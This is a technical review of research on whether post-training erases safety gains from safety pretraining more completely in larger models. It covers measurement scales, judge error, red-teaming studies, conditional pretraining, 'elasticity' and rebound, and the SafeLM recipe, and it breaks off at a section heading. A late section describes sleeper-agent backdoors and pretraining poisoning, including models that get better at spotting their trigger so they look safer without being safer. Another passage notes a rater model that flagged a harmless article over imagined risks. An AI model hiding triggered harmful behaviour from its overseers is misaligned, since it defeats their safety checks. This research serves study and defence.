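# Whether post-training erases safety differences from pretraining more completely in larger models

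## The question and how the survival of a safety gap is measured

A large language model is a neural network that writes text one token at a time, where a token is a word or part of a word. Its size is its number of parameters, the values that training adjusts. Developers train the model in stages. The first and longest is pretraining, in which the model learns to predict the next token across a very large corpus, most of it web text. Some developers then add midtraining, a shorter run on more carefully chosen pretraining-style documents. The result is a base model, which continues whatever text it receives and makes a poor assistant.

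Post-training covers everything that turns the base model into an assistant. It usually starts with supervised fine-tuning (SFT) on example prompts and answers, which is called instruction tuning when the data is general assistant data. Developers then train the model on preferences, which are pairs of answers where a person or another AI system has marked the better one. Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) uses those preferences to build a reward model and trains the assistant to score well on it, while direct preference optimization (DPO) trains the assistant on the preferences directly. Many developers add reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, on tasks such as mathematics and code where a program can check the answer.

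Post-training uses far less data than pretraining. In *Alignment Pretraining*, Tice, Radmard and colleagues (2026) trained models of 6.9 billion parameters on 500 billion tokens in pretraining and 50 billion in midtraining, followed by about 4 billion tokens of SFT and 270,000 preference pairs.

Web text includes harassment, malware and fraud, and a model that has learned to predict such text can produce it on request. Developers usually address this in post-training, by teaching the model to refuse. Some researchers intervene earlier, in the pretraining or midtraining data. They filter out harmful documents, rewrite them, tag them, or add new documents that show good conduct. The result is called a safety-pretrained model. It then goes through post-training, as does a standard model trained on ordinary web data. The question is how much of the difference between the two models remains afterward,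 and whether less of it remains when both are larger.

The second half of the question matters because pretraining is expensive. Tice and colleagues used about 20,000 hours of GPU time to train each of their models, which are small by commercial standards. Experiments at this scale overstate what safer data would do for a commercial model if post-training erases more of the difference in larger models, and understate it if post-training erases less. Tice and colleagues wrote in early 2026 that it was unknown precisely how the effects of such changes to pretraining data scale.

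### The comparison and the fraction

A clean test needs two models of the same size that receive the same post-training and differ only in their pretraining data. *Can Native Safety Travel?* (2026), a paper on copying safety from one model to another, follows the second of these conditions when it evaluates every model after the same safety post-training. The usual harm measure is the attack success rate, the share of harmful requests that a model complies with, so lower is safer. (Despite the name, many tests simply ask for the harmful thing, with no trick in the wording.) Two definitions follow:

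safety gap = harm rate of the standard model − harm rate of the safety-pretrained model

surviving fraction = safety gap after post-training ÷ safety gap between the base models

The hypothesis is that the fraction of the safety gap that survives post-training falls as models get larger. Statisticians call this an interaction, meaning that the effect of one factor depends on the level of another. Testing it takes at least eight measurements: two kinds of pretraining data, before and after post-training, at two model sizes. A study of one size can't test the hypothesis, because even if post-training removed nine tenths of the gap at that size, it might remove the same fraction at every size.

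Plaut (2026), in *Safety Training May Persist Through Helpfulness Optimization in LLM Agents*, computed a measure similar to the surviving fraction. He trained four open models of 7 to 14 billion parameters with DPO, first for safety and then for helpfulness. The numerator is the difference in safety between a model that had both rounds and one that had only the helpfulness round. The denominator is the difference in safety between a model that had only the safety round and one that had only the helpfulness round. On average, 84% of the safety gain persisted. Both rounds were post-training, and the models' makers had already post-trained them, so the result is not evidence about the effects of pretraining data.

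Any ratio of this kind is unreliable when the denominator is small. In *Similar Models Learn Differently*, Lu, Tang and Cavallaro (2026) studied models that matched after instruction tuning and then diverged, so the gap at the start of preference training was close to zero. Instead of dividing by that gap, they measure how much refusal each model loses during preference training, which they call erosion, and compare the losses.

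The tests used before and after post-training can also differ. Base models do not follow chat instructions reliably, so in *Safety Pretraining*, Maini, Goyal and colleagues (2025) rewrote harmful requests as passages for their base models to complete, and used ordinary requests once the models were assistants. The numerator and denominator of the surviving fraction therefore come from different tests. In *Comparison requires valid measurement*, Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2026) argue that two attack success rates can be compared only if they estimate comparable quantities. They liken the usual mistake to a drug trial that compares two-year survival on the new treatment with three-year survival on the old one. This may be less of a problem for comparing model sizes, because if researchers use the same pair of tests at every size, a constant mismatch distorts every surviving fraction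 alike. But a larger base model might recognise a completion prompt as a request where a smaller one does not, and then the mismatch changes with size too.

### What "erased" can mean

The claim that post-training erased a safety gap may mean only that the two assistants now behave alike in ordinary use, refusing the same share of plainly worded harmful requests. It may also mean that they stay alike after benign fine-tuning, which is later training on harmless data unrelated to safety. Or it may mean that they hold up equally well under attack, when someone adds a computed string of characters to the prompt (an adversarial suffix), disguises the request or keeps trying. *When Should We Introduce Safety Interventions During Pretraining?* (2026) tests for all three by measuring assistants after instruction tuning, again after an epoch of training on school mathematics problems, and under adversarial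 suffixes.

Models that behave alike in ordinary use may still differ on the other two measures. In the 1.7-billion-parameter models of Maini and colleagues, instruction tuning nearly closed a safety gap, but the gap reopened after training on school mathematics.

A short calculation shows how the same thing can happen under attack. Suppose one assistant gives a harmful answer to 2% of requests and the other to 1%, and suppose for simplicity that these are also the odds on every single try. Most readers would call the two equally safe. Now let an attacker send each request 50 times and count a success if any of the answers is harmful. The first assistant fails on 1 − 0.98⁵⁰, or about 64% of requests, and the second on 1 − 0.99⁵⁰, or about 39%. One point of difference has become 24. Real models fail on some requests far more readily than on others, so the true figures would differ, but Chouldechova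 and colleagues document the mechanism: a method that counts the best of several hundred attempts will beat one that counts a single attempt almost regardless of merit. (Enough attempts would drive both assistants towards 100% and close the gap again, this time at the ceiling.)

### The same numbers on different scales

Suppose that at a small model size, the standard base model complies with 40% of harmful requests and the safety-pretrained one with 20%, and post-training lowers these rates to 10% and 5%. At a large size, the base models start at the same rates, and post-training lowers them to 2% and 1%. Has post-training erased more of the gap at the large size?

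Measured in percentage points, post-training erases the safety gap more completely in the larger model. The gap starts at 20 points in both sizes. After post-training, 5 points remain in the small model, a surviving fraction of 25%, and 1 point remains in the large model, a surviving fraction of 5%.

Log-odds give another answer. The log-odds of a rate p are

log-odds(p) = ln(p / (1 − p))

where ln is the natural logarithm. Probabilities stop at zero and one, while log-odds run without limit in both directions, so a rate can keep falling in log-odds long after it has run out of points to lose. The gaps become:

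- base models, both sizes: ln(0.40/0.60) − ln(0.20/0.80) = −0.405 + 1.386 = 0.981
- small size after post-training: ln(0.10/0.90) − ln(0.05/0.95) = −2.197 + 2.944 = 0.747
- large size after post-training: ln(0.02/0.98) − ln(0.01/0.99) = −3.892 + 4.595 = 0.703

A third scale is the ratio of the two rates. The standard model is twice as harmful as the safety-pretrained one at every stage and in both sizes, so on this scale post-training has not erased any of the gap.

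| Scale of the gap | Surviving fraction, small size | Surviving fraction, large size |
|---|---|---|
| Percentage points | 25% | 5% |
| Log-odds | 76% | 72% |
| Logarithm of the ratio of rates | 100% | 100% |

The two scales can even give opposite answers about which model keeps more of its safety gap. If the safety-pretrained large model ended at 0.5% instead of 1%, its surviving fraction would be 7.5% in percentage points, still far below the small model's 25%, but 143% in log-odds, about double the small model's 76%.

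Epidemiologists have long had this problem. *Causal inference and effect estimation using observational data*, a guide for medical researchers, points out that if two factors both affect an outcome, the effect of one will always vary with the other on at least one scale. Model size and pretraining data presumably both affect harm rates. A researcher who can choose the scale after seeing the data can therefore expect to find one on which the effect of pretraining data varies with model size, so reporting only that such a scale exists is almost uninformative.

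The right scale depends on what the answer is for. The choice is controversial even in epidemiology, according to *Distributional interaction*, which finds the case for plain differences persuasive. Percentage points are the right unit for estimating how many harmful answers a deployed system will give, because a fall from 2% to 1% means ten fewer harmful answers per thousand harmful requests, regardless of the change in log-odds. Someone who wants to know whether post-training has removed the trace of the pretraining data has reason to prefer log-odds.

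The reason is that a harm rate may reflect an underlying tendency to comply, which the model turns into a yes or a no. *Discourse on measurement* illustrates this with human memory. Two influences on the strength of a memory add up, but they appear to interact once a curve converts strength into the probability of recall. Suppose that later training raises the tendency to comply by 3 units of log-odds in both of the invented large models. Their harm rates go from 2% and 1% to about 29% and 17%. The gap grows from 1 to 12 percentage points, although the gap in log-odds stays the same. It looked erased in ordinary use because, at such low harm rates, a difference in log-odds produces little difference in percentage points.

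That argument is limited because nobody has shown that a model's tendency to comply adds up in log-odds. *Discourse on measurement* notes that scientists are generally willing to treat memory strength as a quantity with equal steps, but that it would be contentious to assume more about how it relates to recall rates than that stronger memories go with higher rates. Log-odds are a useful convention. Still, if larger models lose more of the gap in percentage points but about as much in log-odds, the most likely reason is that post-training pushed their compliance rates closer to zero. Such a result is weak evidence that post-training erased the pretraining difference more completely in larger models.

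### The floor, and what it costs in test prompts

When nearly every score sits at the bottom of a scale, real differences become hard to detect, which is known as the floor effect. *Robustness of statistical methods when measure is affected by ceiling and/or floor*, a simulation study, found that as scores pile up at the limit, the measured difference shrinks towards zero and its confidence interval narrows. Equivalence tests then favour the conclusion that two groups are equivalent, even when they differ. If two post-trained models both have harm rates near zero, the data will therefore look precise and will seem to show that the safety gap has gone, whether or not it has.

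More test prompts help, at a steep price. Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, gives a formula for the number of questions an evaluation needs. With one answer per prompt and no credit for using the same prompts on both models, it reduces to

n = (z₁ + z₂)² × [p(1 − p) + q(1 − q)] / (p − q)²

where p and q are the two harm rates and n is the number of prompts for each model. The values z₁ = 1.96 and z₂ = 0.84 correspond to a two-sided test at the 5% level and to 80% power, that is, an 80% chance of detecting a difference that is really there. The squared sum is 7.85.

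For 10% against 5%, n = 7.85 × (0.0900 + 0.0475) / 0.05² ≈ 432.

For 2% against 1%, n = 7.85 × (0.0196 + 0.0099) / 0.01² ≈ 2,316.

AdvBench, a widely used list of harmful requests, has 520 prompts. That is enough for the small models in the example but far too few for the large ones, where one model would give about ten harmful answers and the other about five. A test would detect that difference roughly one time in four. A researcher who ran AdvBench on both sizes would probably find a significant gap between the small models and none between the large ones, and might report that erasure grows with size, even though the ratio of harmful answers between the models is the same at both sizes.

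Running both models on the same prompts and comparing them prompt by prompt reduces the number of prompts needed. If the scores correlate at 0.5, Miller's illustrative value, the two requirements fall to about 230 and 1,220. *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals* (2025) reports that in controlled experiments such pairing can reveal differences several times smaller at the same power. Two other factors raise the requirement. Paraphrases of one request do not count as separate prompts, and Messing (2026), cited in *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026), found that the standard errors from typical evaluation pipelines are 40 to 60% too small.

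Using log-odds does not make up for having too few prompts, but it does show the resulting uncertainty. With 520 prompts, and treating the base gap as known exactly, the large model's surviving fraction in percentage points is 5%, give or take about 7. In log-odds it is 72%, give or take about 108. Both estimates come from the same fifteen or so harmful answers, but only the log-odds interval shows that the data are consistent with complete erasure, no erasure, or even a gap that has grown.

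Log-odds are also sensitive to mistakes by the judge, the person or program that decides whether an answer counts as harmful. Chouldechova and colleagues set out how such mistakes enter the result:

expected measured rate = TPR × true rate + FPR × (1 − true rate)

TPR is the share of harmful answers that the judge catches, and FPR is the share of harmless answers that it flags by mistake. If the judge has a TPR of 90% and an FPR of 2% for every model, the large models' true rates of 2% and 1% are measured as 3.8% and 2.9%, most of it false alarms. In log-odds, the true surviving fractions are 76% in the small size and 72% in the large, but the measured ones are 64% and 31%. The judge's small error rates therefore produce the size effect that the hypothesis predicts, even though they are the same for every model. In percentage points, the surviving fractions stay at 25% and 5% because the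 judge shrinks every gap by the same factor of 0.88.

A judge can also make different kinds of errors on different models. Chouldechova and colleagues give an example in which two systems each comply with half of all harmful requests and the judge is 80% accurate on both, yet the measured rates are 60% and 46% because the judge's errors fall in different directions. They also cite evidence that measured attack success changes with the length of a model's answers. If large and small models differ in answer length or in how they refuse, the same judge may make different errors at each size. The practical remedy is to have people check a sample of the judge's verdicts separately for each model, which Chouldechova and colleagues say jailbreaking studies rarely do.

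### What changes along with size

Size seldom changes alone, and several of its companions could produce a falling surviving fraction by themselves.

The number of pretraining tokens is the factor that most commonly varies along with model size. Developers normally train larger models on more text, and researchers often do the same on purpose. *Sequential Pretraining Favors Large Models* (2026), for example, increases the training data with model size, so a model with 1 billion parameters sees a correspondingly larger corpus than one with 100 million. That design keeps the ratio of tokens to parameters about the same, which suited that paper's question, but a difference between the two models could then come from either their size or their data. Holding the tokens fixed also has a drawback, because the larger model then gets less text per parameter.

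Training on more tokens lowers the relative dose of a fixed amount of safety text, meaning its share of all pretraining tokens. Lu and colleagues inserted 500 million tokens of safety text into the training of a model with 1 billion parameters. That text was about 1% of everything the model had seen at one point in training (49 billion tokens), but little more than 0.01% at a much later point (about 4 trillion). The protective effect faded as the share fell, even though the parameter count stayed the same. A developer who adds the same safety documents to a small model's short run and a large model's long run will therefore see the effect weaken with size, even if size isn't the cause. Keeping the share constant means giving the larger model more safety text. Whether the share or the absolute amount matters more is an open question, so a careful study would vary both.

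Post-training also differs in amount and kind. The 6.9-billion-parameter models of Tice and colleagues received SFT and DPO but not reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, which they describe as common at the leading laboratories. Comparing such a research model with a large commercial one would mean comparing short post-training with long post-training. Hardware can force a change of method even within a single study. Plaut had too little memory for full training and therefore used LoRA, which leaves the original parameters unchanged and trains a small set of added ones. A group that trained its small model in full and its large model with LoRA would be comparing post-training methods as well as sizes.

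Differences between model families can also be mistaken for effects of size. Models from different developers differ in architecture, tokenization and what the developers filtered out of the pretraining data, often without disclosing it. Plaut's four models come from four developers and range from 7 to 14 billion parameters, so a trend across them would reflect differences between developers at least as much as differences in size. Families released in several sizes avoid much of this problem if the developer used the same data recipe for all of them. Even then, the safety-pretrained models needed for the comparison are usually missing, and someone has to pay to train one at every size.

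## 2022 to 2024: opposed findings on whether size helps fine-tuning prevail

The early evidence on size came from studies of post-training alone. In 2022 researchers at Anthropic reported that assistants trained with RLHF became harder to corrupt as they grew. In 2024 a group at Peking University reported what looks like the opposite: larger models lost newly taught good behaviour faster. Neither group compared a standard model with a safety-pretrained one, so neither measured how much of a safety difference from pretraining survives post-training. Both results are still relevant because the hypothesis depends on how firmly post-training takes hold in models of different sizes.

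### Attacks on assistants of three sizes

Ganguli, Lovitt and colleagues (2022), in *Red Teaming Language Models to Reduce Harms*, hired 324 crowdworkers in the United States to talk to an AI assistant and get it to say harmful things, a practice called red-teaming. The workers made 38,961 attempts, most of them conversations of one to four turns. The assistants had 2.7, 13 or 52 billion parameters, and each size came in four versions:

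- a plain language model, with one sample conversation in its prompt so that it would act as an assistant
- a model with 14 sample conversations that showed helpful, honest and harmless answers
- a model that wrote 16 answers at each turn and kept the two that a preference model rated least harmful
- a model trained with RLHF to score well on that same preference model

Ganguli and colleagues trained the preference model to predict choices that workers made during the red-teaming. At every turn, a worker saw two possible answers and picked the more harmful one.

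Each worker then rated the attack from 0, for no success, to 4. The preference model also scored every answer for harmlessness, and the main analysis used the lowest score in each conversation.

Larger RLHF assistants were clearly harder to attack according to the preference model's scores, while the other three versions showed no trend with size. The workers' ratings showed no clear trend with size for any of the four versions.

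That disagreement weakens the result, because RLHF had trained the assistants to please the preference model that was now grading them. A larger assistant may have become less harmful. It may also have become better at writing the sort of answer that this preference model likes. The workers' ratings do not have that flaw, although they are noisy: when reviewers re-rated 1,000 of the conversations, agreement on the five-point scale was low (a Fleiss's kappa of 0.32, where 1 is perfect agreement). Still, noise averages out. The smallest RLHF model faced 2,498 attempts and the largest 3,081, so if the attempts were independent, the standard error of the difference between their average ratings could not exceed about 0.05 points. A sizeable trend should have been visible. (The attempts were not fully independent, since about 50 people made some 80% of them.)

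Each RLHF assistant learned from a preference model of its own size, so larger assistants also had larger preference models. The trend may therefore reflect better preference models as much as more teachable assistants.

The study supports one premise of the hypothesis, that post-training changes larger models more. By the preference model's scores, plain models were about equally easy to attack at every size, and RLHF shifted the largest models' scores the most. A larger shift might also leave a standard model and a safety-pretrained one behaving almost alike. But Ganguli and colleagues had no safety-pretrained models, so they could not test whether RLHF erases a safety difference from pretraining. Staff also found that the RLHF assistant would still produce offensive text if they asked it to play a malevolent character, an attack missing from the crowdworkers' data.

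### Why Meta left toxic text in

If post-training mostly determines how safe a model is, cleaning the pretraining data may not be worth the effort. Touvron, Martin and colleagues (2023) took roughly that position in *Llama 2*, about a family of Meta models with 7 to 70 billion parameters. They chose not to remove toxic text from the corpus, which contained little of it. A classifier gave about 0.2% of the documents in a sample a toxicity likelihood of one half or more.

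They gave three reasons. Unfiltered data may leave the base model more useful for later tasks, such as detecting hate speech. Filters can also accidentally remove text by or about some demographic groups. And in their experience, models pretrained on less heavily filtered data needed fewer safety training examples to reach a reasonable standard.

The last reason matters most here. A plausible explanation is that a model must have seen abuse to recognise it, and must recognise it to refuse it. Post-training would then improve a standard model's safety faster than a safety-pretrained model's, and the standard model would catch up. Touvron and colleagues mention this as an observation, though, and do not relate it to size.

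The base models were tested at every size on ToxiGen, a benchmark that measures how often a model produces hateful text about various groups. The figures show the percentage of outputs that were toxic and include the earlier Llama 1 family for comparison.

| Size class | Llama 1 base models | Llama 2 base models |
|---|---|---|
| 7 billion | 23.00 | 21.25 |
| 13 billion | 23.08 | 26.10 |
| 33 to 34 billion | 22.57 | 21.19 |
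| 65 to 70 billion | 21.77 | 24.60 |

Toxicity hardly changes with size in Llama 1 and varies without a pattern in Llama 2, even though all four Llama 2 models were trained on the same 2 trillion tokens. The two families had different data mixes, and Llama 2 is less toxic at two sizes and more toxic at the other two, by up to 3 points. A 3-point difference on such a test between one standard model and one safety-pretrained model may therefore be only ordinary variation between models.

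After chat tuning, a floor effect can hide differences of this kind. Suppose tuning reduced every Llama 2 score to a hundredth of its base value. The most and least toxic models, 4.9 points apart as base models, would end 0.05 points apart, or one toxic answer in 2,000. By Miller's formula, detecting that difference would take about 150,000 prompts per model, so all four sizes would look equally nontoxic on any ordinary benchmark.

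### Putting preferences into pretraining

Korbak, Shi and colleagues (2023), in *Pretraining Language Models with Human Preferences*, also wanted to keep undesirable text in the corpus, partly because filtering it out reduces capability. But they objected to letting a model imitate such text throughout pretraining and then trying to train it to stop. They proposed telling the model from the start which text was good.

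"Pretraining Language Models with Human Preferences" compared standard pretraining with five alternatives, using models of 124 million parameters trained on 3.32 billion tokens. The three separate aims were to avoid offensive text, to avoid personal information such as email addresses, and to write Python code that follows the language's official style guide. An automatic scorer graded the text for each aim.

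| Method | What happens to text that scores badly | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Filtering | Training skips any document whose average score is below a threshold | Best or second best at reducing unwanted text, but with the largest loss of capability on two of the three aims |
| Conditional training | The model sees it behind a marker that labels it bad | Best trade-off between good behaviour and capability |
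| Unlikelihood training | Training makes its tokens less probable | A large improvement on offensive text, a small one on the other two aims |
| Reward-weighted regression | It counts for less in training, by a factor of exp(score ÷ β) | A slight improvement, with a considerable loss of capability |
| Advantage-weighted regression | As above, but the weight depends on how far the score exceeds an estimate that the model learns | A slight improvement, with a considerable loss of capability |

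Conditional training works as follows:

1. Split every document into sentences, or into lines if it is code.
2. Score each piece with the automatic scorer.
3. Put a "good" marker in front of each piece that reaches a threshold and a "bad" marker in front of the rest, but leave a random 1% unmarked.
4. Train the model in the ordinary way to predict the next token, markers included.
5. To generate text, start the model off with the "good" marker.

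If c is a marker and x is the piece of text behind it, training maximises

log π(c¹, x¹, c², x², …)

where π is the probability that the model gives to the whole marked document. This is the standard objective on slightly different text. The model learns what offensive writing looks like and also learns that it follows a "bad" marker, so it can keep the knowledge without producing the text.

The average toxicity score of text that the models wrote without a prompt fell from 0.0141 under standard pretraining to 0.0011 under conditional training. Capability fell only slightly, from an average of 72.1 to 71.4 on GLUE, a set of language-understanding tasks. Korbak and colleagues also had another language model search for prompts that would bring out bad behaviour. After ten rounds, conditional training still beat standard pretraining by up to a factor of ten on offensive text and personal information,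 although its scores kept getting worse each round with no sign of levelling off.

Next they tested whether feedback at the end of training could achieve the same result. They took standard models that had completed half or nine tenths of pretraining and switched them to one of the feedback methods for the remaining tokens, so every model trained on the same total amount of text.

Models that had conditional training from the start produced 1.3 instances of personal information per 1,000 characters. Models that received feedback only in the last half of training produced 1.8, and those that received it only in the last tenth produced 2.3. (The paper gives 3.3 billion tokens for the last-tenth run, but the set-up implies about 300 million.) Models that received feedback throughout also resisted attack better. After ten rounds of attack, they produced as much personal information as a model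 with late feedback did after one.

Instruction tuning took between 0.2% and 1.6% of the training budget in the models that Korbak and colleagues cite for comparison. If late training with a tenth of the budget leaves a gap, normal post-training might leave a larger one.

But the models differed in how much feedback they received as well as when they received it. The model that had feedback from the start received about 3.3 billion tokens of it, and the others received 1.7 billion or 0.3 billion. Korbak and colleagues conclude that good behaviour depends closely on how much feedback a model gets during training. Their best model also went through no ordinary post-training before they measured its behaviour. They fine-tuned it on the GLUE tasks, but those tasks involve no text generation, so the scores show only that it could still classify sentences. The experiment therefore shows that a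 standard model with late safety training ends up worse than one with safety training throughout, but not whether the second model would keep its advantage after ordinary post-training.

Every model in the study had 124 million parameters, about a twentieth of the smallest that Ganguli and colleagues used. Citing earlier work on memorisation and forgetting, Korbak and colleagues wrote that large models resist forgetting their training data, and more so as they grow. If so, late correction should become less effective with size.

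### The compression argument

Ji, Wang and colleagues (2024) turned a similar expectation into a theory in *Language Models Resist Alignment*. They call a model elastic if a small amount of further training can return it to roughly its behaviour before post-training.

Their argument starts from the equivalence between predicting text and compressing it. A good code uses −log₂ p bits for a token to which the model assigned probability p, so a token with probability one half takes one bit and one with probability 1 in 1,024 takes ten. A model that predicts a dataset well can therefore compress it into fewer bits, and the number of bits measures how well the model fits that dataset.

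Now let one model compress three datasets together: D₁, the huge pretraining corpus; D₂, the much smaller post-training data; and D₃, a still smaller set of later fine-tuning data. A model with limited capacity does best overall by fitting the largest dataset most closely. Ji and colleagues ask what happens to the fit on D₁ and D₂ as D₃ grows, and derive

dγ₂/dl = Θ(k × dγ₁/dl), where k = |D₁| / |D₂| and l = |D₃| / |D₂|

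Here γ₁ and γ₂ measure how poorly the model compresses D₁ and D₂, the bars give dataset size, and Θ means "equal up to a constant factor". In words, new training damages what the model learned in post-training about k times as fast as what it learned in pretraining. Tice and colleagues used 550 billion tokens before post-training and about 4 billion for SFT, so k is about 140.

The constant factor could make this difference much smaller. In the proof, the damage ratio is k divided by α², where α describes how unevenly probability is spread over the possible texts in a dataset. With a k of 140, the ratio is about 16 if α is 3 but only 1.4 if α is 10, which would make post-training hardly more fragile than pretraining. Nobody has measured α for real training data. Ji and colleagues assume it is large, and they name the assumed distribution as the main limitation of their theory.

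The theory also treats the model as if it had learned all three datasets at once. Real models learn the post-training data last, which presumably gives that data more influence than its share of the tokens would suggest.

The number of parameters also does not appear in the relation between the two rates. Model size can affect k if developers give larger models more pretraining text but the same post-training. That would be an effect of data, and it would disappear in a comparison that kept the ratio fixed. Any claim that elasticity grows with the number of parameters therefore needs experimental evidence.

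### Resistance and rebound

The first set of experiments tested for resistance, meaning that a model is harder to move away from its pretraining than back towards it. Ji and colleagues fine-tuned the base models Llama 2 7B, Llama 2 13B and Llama 3 8B. They saved a copy of each model after each third of the data and collected each copy's answers to a set of prompts. Then they trained the earlier copies on the later copies' answers (a step forward) and the later copies on the earlier copies' answers (a step back). They did this with three datasets, covering general instructions, truthful answers and safe answers.

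The step back had the lower training loss in all 27 comparisons. That is consistent with resistance, but the two losses are measured on different texts. If fine-tuning makes a model's answers more varied or detailed, they become harder to predict, and the step forward will have the higher loss even without resistance.

The two Llama 2 models allow a rough check on the effect of size, since the same developer trained both on the same number of tokens. Subtracting the backward loss from the forward loss gives nine differences for each model. The difference is larger for the 13-billion-parameter model in four cases and for the 7-billion-parameter model in five, so resistance shows no trend between these two sizes.

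For their better-known result, on rebound, Ji and colleagues first trained models on 1,000 to 10,000 good examples and then on 100 to 2,000 bad ones. The good and bad examples were positive and negative film reviews in one experiment, and safe and unsafe answers to questions in the other. In Gemma 2B and Llama 2 7B, the models trained on more good examples started out better, declined faster once training on bad examples began, and ended up worse. The decline slowed after the initial drop, which Ji and colleagues take as a sign that the model was by then close to its pretraining behaviour.

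Ji and colleagues repeated the experiment on Qwen models of 0.5, 4 and 7 billion parameters. In larger models, the first drop was faster and the later decline was slower. This is the main evidence that size hinders post-training. They show the results as curves but leave estimating how much the effect grows with each step in size to future work.

Three further checks used the film reviews. The pattern held when DPO replaced SFT in the second round of training, and when the order was reversed so that bad examples came first. Rebound also appeared in a Qwen model with 72 billion parameters. This shows that it exists in large models, but a single case adds no evidence for the trend.

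Ji and colleagues also compared TinyLlama checkpoints pretrained on 2.0, 2.5 and 3.0 trillion tokens, and found that rebound grew with the amount of text even though the number of parameters stayed the same. They found the same between 0.1 and 1.0 trillion tokens. If the larger Qwen models had also seen more text, that could explain some or all of the apparent effect of size.

A simpler explanation for the trend with size is that larger models learn faster from a handful of examples. A large model that receives 100 unsafe answers may pick up the new behaviour quickly because it learns everything quickly, then slow down because it has little left to learn. The reversed experiment fits this explanation as well as it fits elasticity, since the larger model adopted the newest behaviour sooner in both directions. Fast learning alone doesn't explain why models given more good examples ended up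 worse, so it can't replace elasticity altogether. But that finding concerns the amount of post-training, not model size, which is the question here.

Ji and colleagues used only data that directly opposed the earlier training. An experiment with harmless, unrelated data, such as school mathematics, could separate the two explanations. The theory allows D₃ to be any dataset that differs from the other two, so if it is right, training on mathematics should also erode safety training, and erode it faster in larger models. If larger models simply learn faster, they should learn the mathematics without losing their safety training.

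*Continual Safety Alignment via Gradient-Based Sample Selection* (2026) nonetheless treats the trend as established. It cites the trend among the findings that validate elasticity, and extends the theory from whole datasets to individual training examples.

### How a gap can be erased and still come back

Ganguli and colleagues measured models straight after post-training, while Ji and colleagues measured the effect of further training that worked against it. A larger model could do better than a smaller one in the first test and worse in the second. A safety gap could also differ between the two tests, as a small extension of the previous section's invented example shows.

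In that example, post-training cut a gap of 20 points to 5 in the small pair and to 1 in the large pair. Suppose that later training now takes each model part of the way back to its own base model's rate, and call that part r. If s is the surviving fraction straight after post-training, the surviving fraction afterwards is

s′ = (1 − r) × s + r

Let r be 20% for the small models and 50% for the large ones, in keeping with stronger rebound at larger sizes.

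| Stage | Gap, small models | Gap, large models |
|---|---|---|
| Base models | 20 points | 20 points |
| After post-training | 5 points (25% survives) | 1 point (5% survives) |
| After later training | 8 points (40% survives) | 10.5 points (53% survives) |

A researcher who stopped at the second row would conclude that post-training erases more of the gap in larger models, while one who tested only after the later training would conclude the reverse, even though both measured correctly. The second row is the relevant result for a developer who never trains the assistant again, and the third is the relevant one for a developer who releases the model for others to fine-tune.

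The calculation depends on each model returning to its own base model's behaviour, as elasticity predicts. Safety pretraining would then still be useful after post-training was lost, because the model would return to safer behaviour than one pretrained on ordinary web text. Ji and colleagues suggest that cleaner pretraining data would help, although they doubt that it is cost-effective.

But they did not test this prediction, because they never trained two models whose pretraining data differed in safety. Training on unsafe answers moves every model towards the same unsafe answers. If larger models respond more strongly to this training, a standard and a safety-pretrained model would both end up complying with nearly everything, and the gap between them would stay closed. Maini and colleagues found that the gap reopened after training on school mathematics, which is closer to what the theory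 predicts, but their result comes from a single model size.

### Behaviours that someone planted

Two studies from 2024 examined the persistence of behaviours deliberately put into a model. In *Sleeper Agents*, Hubinger and colleagues studied models that act normally until a trigger appears in the prompt, then do something harmful. According to the survey *Security Concerns for Large Language Models* (2025), the hidden behaviour can survive SFT, RLHF and adversarial training, in which developers provoke bad behaviour to train it away. Some models even became better at recognising their trigger during adversarial training, so they looked safer without becoming safer.

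In *Persistent Pre-Training Poisoning of LLMs*, Zhang, Rando and colleagues (2024) planted four kinds of behaviour during pretraining, which makes their study closer to the present question in one respect. They trained models with 600 million to 7 billion parameters from scratch, then applied SFT and DPO. Three of the four kinds of behaviour measurably persisted.

The main result of Zhang and colleagues is that some of the behaviour remains after post-training. This does not establish whether post-training removes less of it in larger models, which would require comparing how much remains at each size.

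Even a clear trend with size would be hard to apply to safety pretraining, since a planted behaviour can survive simply because post-training never touches it. Some planted behaviours, like those in *Sleeper Agents*, depend on a trigger that ordinary users never type and post-training data almost never contains, so post-training does little to change how the model responds to the trigger. Zhang and colleagues also manipulated beliefs that models express to ordinary users without any trigger, but general post-training may seldom touch a belief about one subject. The tendency to help with harmful requests, by contrast, is spread over countless ordinary prompts, and post-training acts on it directly by training on those prompts repeatedly.

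Triggered behaviours may also persist more in larger models while differences in general harmfulness persist less. A larger model is probably better at distinguishing a rare trigger from other inputs, which would help it keep a triggered behaviour while its ordinary answers improve. The same ability could help it learn from post-training which requests to refuse, which would erase more of a safety gap.

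## 2025: safety-pretrained models of about 1.7 billion parameters

In 2025, Maini and colleagues took a standard model and a safety-pretrained model, each with 1.7 billion parameters, through the same post-training and measured both along the way. None of the studies up to 2024 had done this. As mentioned earlier, the safety gap between the two models reopened after training on school mathematics. Maini and colleagues tested only one size, but other researchers have since reused their data and their released model, SafeLM, and one group has trained a related design at four sizes.

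### The recipe

Maini and colleagues began with the corpus of SmolLM2, an open family of small models, which consists mainly of educational web pages. GPT-4o-mini rated a sample of pages for risk, from 0 (safe) to 5. Two cheaper raters then scored the full corpus: a language model with 7 billion parameters and a small classifier trained on the first ratings. Each page kept the higher of its two scores, which catches more harmful text at the price of more false alarms. (Some candidate raters were far too nervous. A Llama model gave a 4 to an article about a student's robotic sunglasses, citing self-harm and radiation exposure.)

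Pages that scored 0 went into training unchanged. Llama 3.1 8B rewrote pages that scored 1 to 3, keeping the facts and adding context. For example, a web page showing a postcard of a 1920 lynching in Minnesota became a conversation in which a parent explains the picture to a child. This rewriting produced about 100 billion tokens.

Pages rated 4 or 5 became dialogues in which one speaker asks for something harmful and the other politely declines and explains why. Llama then turned the dialogues into articles with a moral lesson, so that the training data would also present these principles outside conversation.

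Some harmful text stayed in the corpus with a warning token scattered through it, at about 5% of positions. This resembles the "bad" marker of Korbak and colleagues, except that the warnings appear at random places inside the text. A model that has learned where the token tends to appear can use it to steer its own answers, with a decoding method called SafeBeam:

1. Extend each candidate answer by several possible next tokens.
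2. For each extension, compute the probability that the warning token would come next.
3. Discard the half with the highest probabilities.
4. Keep the most likely of the remaining candidates and repeat.

All the models then received instruction tuning on the same mixture of ordinary conversations and safety examples, except that those pretrained with the warning token also saw some tagged examples. Refusals made up about a tenth of the mixture, which makes the comparison harder for safety pretraining because the standard model also learns to refuse. None of the models received preference training or reinforcement learning.

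### Three measurements

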